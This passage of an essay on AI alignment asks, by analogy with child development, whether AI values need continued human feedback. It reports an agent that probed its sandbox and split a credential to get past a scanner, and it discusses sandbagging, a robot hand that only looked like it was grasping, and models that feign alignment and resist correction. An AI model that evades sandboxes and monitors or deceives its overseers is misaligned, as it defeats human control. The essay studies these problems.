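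The same project also shows that we could easily mistake a missing value for a lost one. Anthropic's companion article, *Teaching Claude Why*, concludes that the blackmail came mostly from the pretrained model and that post-training had failed to discourage it. The researchers had also considered whether post-training had accidentally encouraged it. Most of that training was ordinary chat. The model seemed well behaved in conversation but had never learned to behave that way in the dilemmas, so further training had little to preserve.

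### How quickly training can repair bad conduct, and how long repairs last

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad conduct, such as deception, flattery and cheating. The agents worked mostly on small models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each attempt was limited to about half an hour of training on one chip. For all ten problems, the agents' best method improved the model's score on a test the agents had not seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

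In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This version had received some alignment training but lacked most of what Anthropic normally provides. After training on about 2,400 examples, it reached 65% on a combined measure of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model. People defined what counted as bad conduct, but an AI system did nearly all the correcting.

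Correction can therefore take little time and few resources when developers know what to look for and can measure it. But Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), published a month earlier, also lists this as an important next question, along with whether repeating some of the earlier training would help.

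Deception is a particularly difficult case. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, Apollo Research and OpenAI found in September 2025 that models can pursue undesirable goals and deliberately underperform while appearing aligned. Suppose developers train a model not to deceive and then put it through months of reinforcement learning on programming. If it still looks honest at the end, it may have stayed honest, or it may only ever have learned to look honest. To tell which, the developers would need to test it in situations where it could gain by deceiving and had no sign that anyone was checking, as Liu's study did with children and a die.

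### Concepts and values in the same model

All these experiments are relevant to upkeep. To test the translation claim, researchers would have to change a concept that a value depends on, then measure both the concept and the value. No published experiment seems to have done this with an AI model, although several come close.

Elcock and colleagues did look inside their models. For each of seven aspects of conduct, such as refusing harmful requests or seeking power, they compared the model's internal activity on examples of the conduct and examples of its opposite. They then calculated how far apart the two sets were after further training, relative to before:

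$$\frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{pos}} - \mu_{\text{neg}} \rVert_{\text{after}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{pos}} - \mu_{\text{neg}} \rVert_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{pos}}$ and $\mu_{\text{neg}}$ are the averages of the two sets. A ratio below 1 means the model distinguishes the two kinds of conduct less sharply than it did. Changes in this ratio correlated with changes in behaviour, with absolute values between 0.57 and 0.95. This is better evidence of a changed disposition than answers alone. But the model's distinction between refusing and complying is part of the disposition itself, whereas the translation claim is about concepts such as "person" or "lie", which a learner uses to work out what the value applies to.

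Two papers track concepts more directly. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) matches a model's concepts after one stage of post-training with its concepts after the next, and the missing experiment would need a tool of this kind. *MENTIS* (2026) found that alignment training changes a model's representation of moral and political concepts more than that of factual ones (1.74 against 1.47 on the paper's own measure). In that result, value training changes concepts, which is the reverse of what the translation claim describes.

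*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) examined both concepts and conduct in one model. After fine-tuning on medical conversations that recommended waiting before seeking urgent care, the model made less use of several concepts for acute symptoms and more use of concepts for diet and long-term risk. Its advice also changed, but the same examples taught it both changes, so we can't tell whether the new use of concepts changed the advice. The change in how much the model used existing concepts also falls short of the restructuring that Carey describes in children.

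The usual order of training helps to explain the gap. A child learns to be gentle with living things years before she learns biology, whereas a language model is trained on biology textbooks before developers shape its conduct. Its trained values have therefore seldom had to survive a major conceptual change. They would have to do so more often under a proposal to train models to have good values from the start.

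Researchers could train a small model on text in which only animals count as alive, teach it not to harm living things, and check that it applies the rule. They would then make four copies and train each one differently. One would learn unrelated facts, and the other three would learn that plants are alive too, from lessons that never mention how to treat plants. Ding's team similarly separated concept from value when they taught three-year-olds about other minds.

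| Further training | If only the upkeep claim is true | If only the translation claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated facts | The value weakens | The value lasts |
| New concept only | The value weakens | The model spares animals but not plants |
| New concept, with reminders about animals | The value lasts | The model spares animals but not plants |
| New concept, with the rule restated to include plants | The value lasts | The value lasts and covers plants |

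If neither claim is true, the value should last in all four copies, and the three that learn the new concept should extend the value to plants without help. The second and third copies are the most informative, because reminders in the old terms would help maintain the value but not translate it into the new concept.

The method is feasible because Tice and colleagues have already trained models from scratch while controlling what they read about one subject, and a smaller model would probably be enough. It would be harder to show that the model's concept had really changed and that it hadn't just learned to say "plants are alive". Researchers could ask it about unfamiliar cases, such as whether a seed or a coral can die, and look for a matching change in its internal activity. They would also have to decide beforehand whether a model that understands the biology but still spares only animals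 has failed to translate its value or has kept exactly the value they taught it.

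## What the childhood evidence implies for overseeing AI

Someone who argues from childhood that AI systems will need continued human feedback has to take four steps:

1. Children's values mostly last while their concepts change.
2. They last because other people keep giving the children feedback.
3. Training an AI system is like raising a child in the respect that matters here.
4. So an AI system's values will last as its capabilities grow only if people keep giving it feedback.

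Optimists who cite the stability of human values accept the first and third steps but replace the second with the claim that learners preserve their values themselves. They conclude that an AI system could do the same. Both arguments therefore depend on the comparison between children and AI systems.

The second step can be read weakly or strongly. The weak reading is that the feedback was always present and would have preserved the child's values whether or not the child could have kept them alone. The strong reading is that the values would have faded or gone wrong without it. The weak reading is enough to answer the optimist, because if children always had feedback, the fact that they kept their values doesn't show whether they would have kept them without it.

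Some invented numbers show what this does to the optimist's evidence. Suppose he starts out 50% confident that learned values can survive conceptual change unaided. If they can, he would expect children's values to last with probability 0.9 even without help, and if they can't, with probability 0.3. Let $q$ be the probability that other people's feedback would have preserved the values anyway. The probability of seeing values last is then

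$$q + 0.9(1-q) \quad \text{or} \quad q + 0.3(1-q)$$

depending on whether values can survive unaided. If $q$ is 0, seeing that children's values last should raise his confidence from 50% to 75%. If $q$ is 0.5, it should rise to only 59%, and if $q$ is 1 it should stay at 50%. It never falls below 50%. So finding out that children had help takes away a reason to expect AI values to last, but it doesn't give us a reason to expect them to fail.

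The strong reading would give us one, but the evidence for it is mixed. For two years after their mentors left, children in Bonn and Cologne kept most of what the mentors had added, while children in House's experiments changed how much they shared when adults presented a new norm. Even if the strong reading were true of children, the third step could fail, for example because time alone doesn't change a model.

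### Copying how people form values

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, defends the third step. On AXRP, a podcast hosted by Daniel Filan, he argued that the best way to align an AI system is to have it form values through a process as close as possible to the one that forms human values. He compared this to reproducing a painting. A photograph captures the colours more exactly than a second painter would, but it leaves out the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint. If we don't know which features matter, we are more likely to reproduce them by repeating the process that produced them. Filan objected that a camera gives finer control over what it does capture. Pope replied that the analogy fails there, because AI researchers have no working alternative to deep learning that would correspond to the camera.

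Pope thinks human learning and AI training are already similar. The brain learns mostly by predicting sensory input, and a language model learns mostly by predicting text. Rewards then steer what each has learned. He welcomed an experiment that mixed human preferences into pretraining because it made AI training more like learning in the brain, where reward circuitry supervises a person's thinking throughout life.

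Pope thinks that much of the feedback on a person's values comes from inside the person and some comes from other people. He doesn't claim that human values last without continued feedback. People tell each other which preferences they would like each other to have, and this affects which parts of their own thinking they endorse and want to keep. Someone may want to remain a good person, for example, but not care whether she stays better at one programming language than another. If developers should copy the human process because they don't know which parts of it matter, they also have some reason to copy the lifelong correction.

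Pope is also sceptical of introspection, because it reveals the result of a person's learning but not the process. This weakens the example of the physics undergraduates. A student may notice that learning quantum mechanics hasn't changed her taste in art, but she can't tell by introspection what kept it the same.

Alex Turner, who developed "shard theory" with Pope, also thinks alignment researchers should study people. According to shard theory, a person's values are many separate influences on her decisions. She learned each one in particular situations, and similar situations activate it. Turner's favourite example is the problem of building a mind that cares about diamonds. He points out that many people do care about diamonds, so some causal process must lead a mind to care about them. Theorists had treated the problem as one about idealised agents, and got stuck on the ontological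 crises such agents would face.

Critics reply that people value diamonds for their beauty or as signs of wealth, not as arrangements of carbon atoms. If so, a jewellery lover who learns new physics is like the undergraduate, since her value never depended on the concept that changed. Other critics say that human ways of forming values wouldn't work in a much more capable system. Defenders of shard theory answer that no bird can lift a ton, but aeroplanes lift far more using the same aerodynamics. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the limits of human kindness settle the question. However, engineers can calculate how much a wing will lift, and nobody yet has a comparable way to work out how a value will change as a mind becomes more capable.

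Turner has suggested two ways a value could survive as an agent's capabilities grow. Suppose the agent values diamonds. While training keeps rewarding decisions based on its old concept of a diamond, it reinforces that concept, so a stranger one has little chance to replace it. Later, once the agent can predict how further training would change it, it may protect its own values. If it predicts that some experience would make it care less about diamonds, it expects fewer diamonds as a result, so it avoids the experience.

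Only the later mechanism would preserve a value without outside support, since the earlier one depends on continued reward. But the later mechanism can't start until the agent understands how training affects it, and the value has to be strong by then. It also doesn't help the agent translate the value into new concepts. To judge whether a plan leads to fewer diamonds, the agent must already know what counts as a diamond in its new model of the world. Similarly, a girl could firmly resolve to stay gentle with living things and still trample dandelions because she doesn't realize they are alive. And an agent would guard a bad value as carefully as a good one, so if training had taught it something slightly wrong, it would resist people's attempts to correct the mistake.

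### How much of the work parents do

Some people in alignment discussions argue that parents succeed because they understand their children's inductive biases, meaning their tendencies to generalise from experience in some ways rather than others. If a boy scowls as he agrees to clean his room for a snack, his father can guess that he won't clean it once the snacks stop. Parents don't have to make every reward safe for a genius to pursue without limit. On this view, developers who understood how training generalises could likewise use imperfect rewards and still get a well-behaved system.

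Sceptics find it funny to suggest that parents pass on their values through a good grasp of learning theory. They think deliberate teaching explains little of why children end up with their parents' values. Children share their parents' genes, grow up in surroundings like those their parents grew up in, and copy adults who aren't paying them any attention. One sceptic guessed that about 35% of children might come to love the piano if their parents set out to make them love it, compared with perhaps 3% otherwise. He thinks parents have real influence when they try, but that children mostly end up similar to their parents without anyone trying.

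If the sceptics are right, the second step is doubtful when "feedback" means deliberate correction. Their view fits the twin studies and Lancy's observation that adults in many societies rarely teach children on purpose. But an AI system may still need as much correction as the four-step argument claims. A model shares no genes with its developers and doesn't grow up in a home, so developers have to provide deliberately whatever genes and home life give a child, unless the model picks it up from human writing.

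Defenders of the original argument can reply that developers choose an AI system's rewards and learning settings, whereas parents have to accept the brain their child was born with. Developers therefore have more control than parents, but they have much less experience of what their choices do. Parents can also draw on their own experience of being children, and developers have nothing comparable for language models.

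### Values from the first word

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, want developers to bring up a model "much like a child". They object that developers now give a model most of its abilities before trying to align it, which makes the values fairly easy for anyone to remove. They would instead put values into the training text from the start, so that a model's values are hard to separate from its knowledge and skills.

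The proposal is to rewrite all the pretraining text as the experience of a single "I". The model would read *Moby Dick* through an account by someone reading it today. An encyclopedia entry on forestry would become a conversation in which a kind grandfather explains forestry and says something about looking after the land. The text would also go from simple to complex. For honesty, for example, the model would first read simple definitions, then historical cases of corruption and their consequences, and later hard dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law.

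The curriculum itself contains a good deal of continued feedback. Someone restates what honesty means each time the model has learned enough to understand a harder version of it, as other people do for a child according to the translation claim. Aydin and colleagues are arguing against leaving the teaching of values until the end, not against continued feedback.

The proposal would also make the translation problem more pressing, because a model that learned "don't lie" from simple sentences would have to keep the rule as it learned more about minds. Aydin and colleagues expect the early start to help anyway, because it gives bad habits less chance to form. However, they ran no experiments, and in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, good examples worked nearly as well when they came only at the end of pretraining.

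People couldn't rewrite that much text by hand, so Aydin and colleagues suggest having an existing aligned model do it. This teacher would eventually pass on all its knowledge and skills to the student, along with its values. They argue that its weak alignment would hold because nobody would be trying to subvert it while it worked. But a teacher can only restate honesty in terms it understands. The student would lose this help once it learned things the teacher hasn't learned, and the four-step argument is about that period.

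Aydin and colleagues warn against relying too much on intuitions that treat a model like a person, though they note that humans are the only example we have of aligning an organism with general intelligence. They also concede that early training might well not be enough on its own, in which case it would add a layer of protection to today's methods.

### An overseer who leaves the room

Another argument for oversight starts with an extreme case of de Blanc's problem, in which an AI system models everything as quantum fields and has no built-in idea of a person. Its developers want it to do what a wise philosopher would approve of, so they reward it whenever its answers match his. While he is there to answer, it doesn't matter how the system represents him, because the developers can compare its predictions with what he says and correct any mismatch.

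If the philosopher then leaves, the system has to act on what he would have approved of, relying on whatever inside it used to produce the right predictions. That may have been a good model of his beliefs. But it could also have been a model of the sound waves in one corner of his office, which matched his opinions perfectly as long as he was sitting there. Both models would have earned the same rewards, and their predictions would differ only after he had gone. In the earlier notation, the philosopher supplies $\phi$ case by case while he is present, and the system has to supply it afterwards.

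Having someone always present, as some people suggest in reply, is realistic for a few important decisions but not for every answer a popular chatbot gives. A better reply is that the system has had enormous practice at reading people's opinions off its quantum fields, because it had to in order to predict their writing, and this practice should carry over. Those who use the example accept that a system with more ordinary concepts might well learn the philosopher's actual beliefs, and they intend the quantum system as a worst case. Language models learn from human writing, so they are probably much closer to the ordinary case, although training that rewards only results might move them away from it.

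Developers can't easily test whether an AI system behaves well only when it is watched, because they are watching it during every test. Kochanska's team could leave a four-year-old alone with the forbidden toys and film her because she didn't suspect a camera, but a capable AI system may suspect that it is being observed.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Children want approval from the people who correct them. A girl who has torn up the seedlings may stop partly because her father's disappointment bothers her, and Grusec and Goodnow's second step, in which a child accepts the message, depends on motives like this. AI training changes a model's weights without requiring any such acceptance. This makes correction more dependable in one way, since a child can ignore her parents. But training that rewards approval may produce a system that is good at winning approval, which is different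 from caring about the people who give it.

People also mostly learn to get along with others who are about as powerful as they are. A boy who bullies his classmates loses friends and eventually meets someone stronger. Some alignment researchers doubt that a person would care much about others if he had been able to overpower anyone who opposed him since birth, citing how people treat animals. Others reply that vegans care about creatures much weaker than themselves, and that parents will give up a great deal for a helpless infant. So people can learn to care about the weak, but they don't do so reliably enough for developers to assume that a powerful AI system would.

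Parents also intend to stop correcting their children eventually. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that caregivers have always had to solve an alignment problem, since they raise intelligent, autonomous beings who share their values but can also change and even reject those values. Each generation grows up in a somewhat different world, so children need some freedom to invent goals that suit it, and caregivers have to judge when to guide and when to let go.

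By this standard, a daughter who gives up some of her parents' values hasn't necessarily gone wrong, and a parent who never stops correcting her has partly failed. Developers who took childhood as their model would have to decide which changes in an AI system's values to accept as growing up. They would also take a bigger risk than parents do when they stop correcting. Other people can usually restrain a young adult who turns out badly, and he still lives under the laws that Aristotle thought adults need. A sufficiently capable AI system might be beyond such restraints.

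A child eventually outgrows her parents' ability to judge her work. If she becomes a surgeon, they can't tell whether she took a dangerous shortcut, but other surgeons can. If an AI system became better than any human surgeon, only other AI systems could check its work in this way. Human overseers have already had a similar problem on a small scale. In an early experiment, people gave feedback throughout training, rewarding a simulated robot hand when it seemed to grasp a ball. Their feedback taught the system to place the hand between the ball and the camera so that it only looked like grasping.

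The invented model from earlier can show how much this might matter if the upkeep claim were true of AI systems. Let $s$ be the share of lapses that overseers can recognise, and let each time step stand for a stretch of other training instead of a month. The value then settles at

$$v^* = \frac{0.2\,s}{0.2\,s + 0.05}$$

If overseers recognise every lapse, the value settles at 0.8. It settles at 0.67 if they recognise half, 0.5 if they recognise a quarter and 0.29 if they recognise a tenth. Losing the first half of their ability to recognise lapses therefore lowers the value much less than losing the rest. These figures are optimistic because they leave out cases where overseers reward lapses, as they did with the robot hand.

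Other AI systems could do some of the judging, much as classmates correct each other. But classmates can all overlook the same thing, as six-year-olds may when they think about plants. An AI monitor may likewise overlook the same things as the model it monitors, especially if the two learned from similar data.

An AI system might also resist correction. Children often do this openly, so their parents can at least tell that the correction hasn't worked. A system that had formed its own goals and understood its training could instead behave as its developers wished so that they would have no reason to change it. More feedback would then only make it better at pretending. Such a system would be Turner's self-guarding agent with the wrong values. If this is a real possibility, the timing of feedback matters as much as its duration, because developers would need to get the values right before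 the system was capable of pretending.

Developers have an advantage over parents because they can access the weights directly, but they also face the problems of an AI system outgrowing or deceiving its overseers, which have no close parallel in ordinary families. All of these differences affect whether feedback would work, which the four-step argument assumes, so an AI system could need continued feedback and be unable to benefit from it.

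### What OpenAI did in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI published several accounts of how it oversees its most capable models. Because the company is describing its own work, these accounts are better evidence of what oversight developers think is necessary than of how well that oversight works.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. It was told to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the public benchmark's instructions asked for them on the website GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential,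 so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when it needed them.

Earlier models had given up when they hit such barriers. Like the honest three-year-olds in Ding's experiment, they may have stayed within limits only because they lacked the skill to do otherwise. So these incidents are good evidence that more capable models need new checks, but not that the new model lost a respect for limits that earlier models had.

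OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained it further. One problem it had found was that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. It also added a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of a model's actions, because steps that each look harmless can lead to a harmful outcome. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

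In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The following month, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It now requires stronger evidence of good conduct throughout training, and for its most capable models it applies its main alignment methods at more stages of reinforcement learning. Automated systems watch for dangerous behaviour and alert staff, who are supposed to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as running the models it monitors. The company also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, which would make their shared blind spots more important.

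Not all of the measures OpenAI describes are feedback in the sense of the four-step argument. Only the further training is meant to change what the model is disposed to do. A sandbox is like a gate across the stairs, which keeps a toddler safe without teaching her anything, and she can still fall if someone leaves it open. Monitoring is like watching the child, which affects her values only if someone then corrects her.

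In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed that developers be required to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. The company hopes these will eventually become "safety cases", the structured arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. It admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. That is a practical reason to keep checking models as they improve, even if children turn out to keep their values without adult correction.

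According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use afterwards. They advise developers to check training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, to track whether models can detect that they are being tested, and to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders. If graders rewarded reasoning that looks good, a model could learn to leave its real plans out of it.

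OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends more on sandboxes and monitoring during training. As a model gets wider access, its alignment matters more. Parents do much the same when they take down the stair gate and later hand over a house key. But OpenAI still monitors its frontier models in most settings after release, so it hasn't reached the point at which a parent stops supervising.

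None of these measures tests whether a model would have kept its values with less correction, because OpenAI has no reason to stop correcting a model it intends to use. One of the September guidelines could help answer that question. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI wants researchers who investigate serious misconduct by a model to trace how it arose by removing or rerunning parts of the training. If they also tested earlier copies of the model in the same situation, they could find out whether it had once behaved well there or had never learned to.
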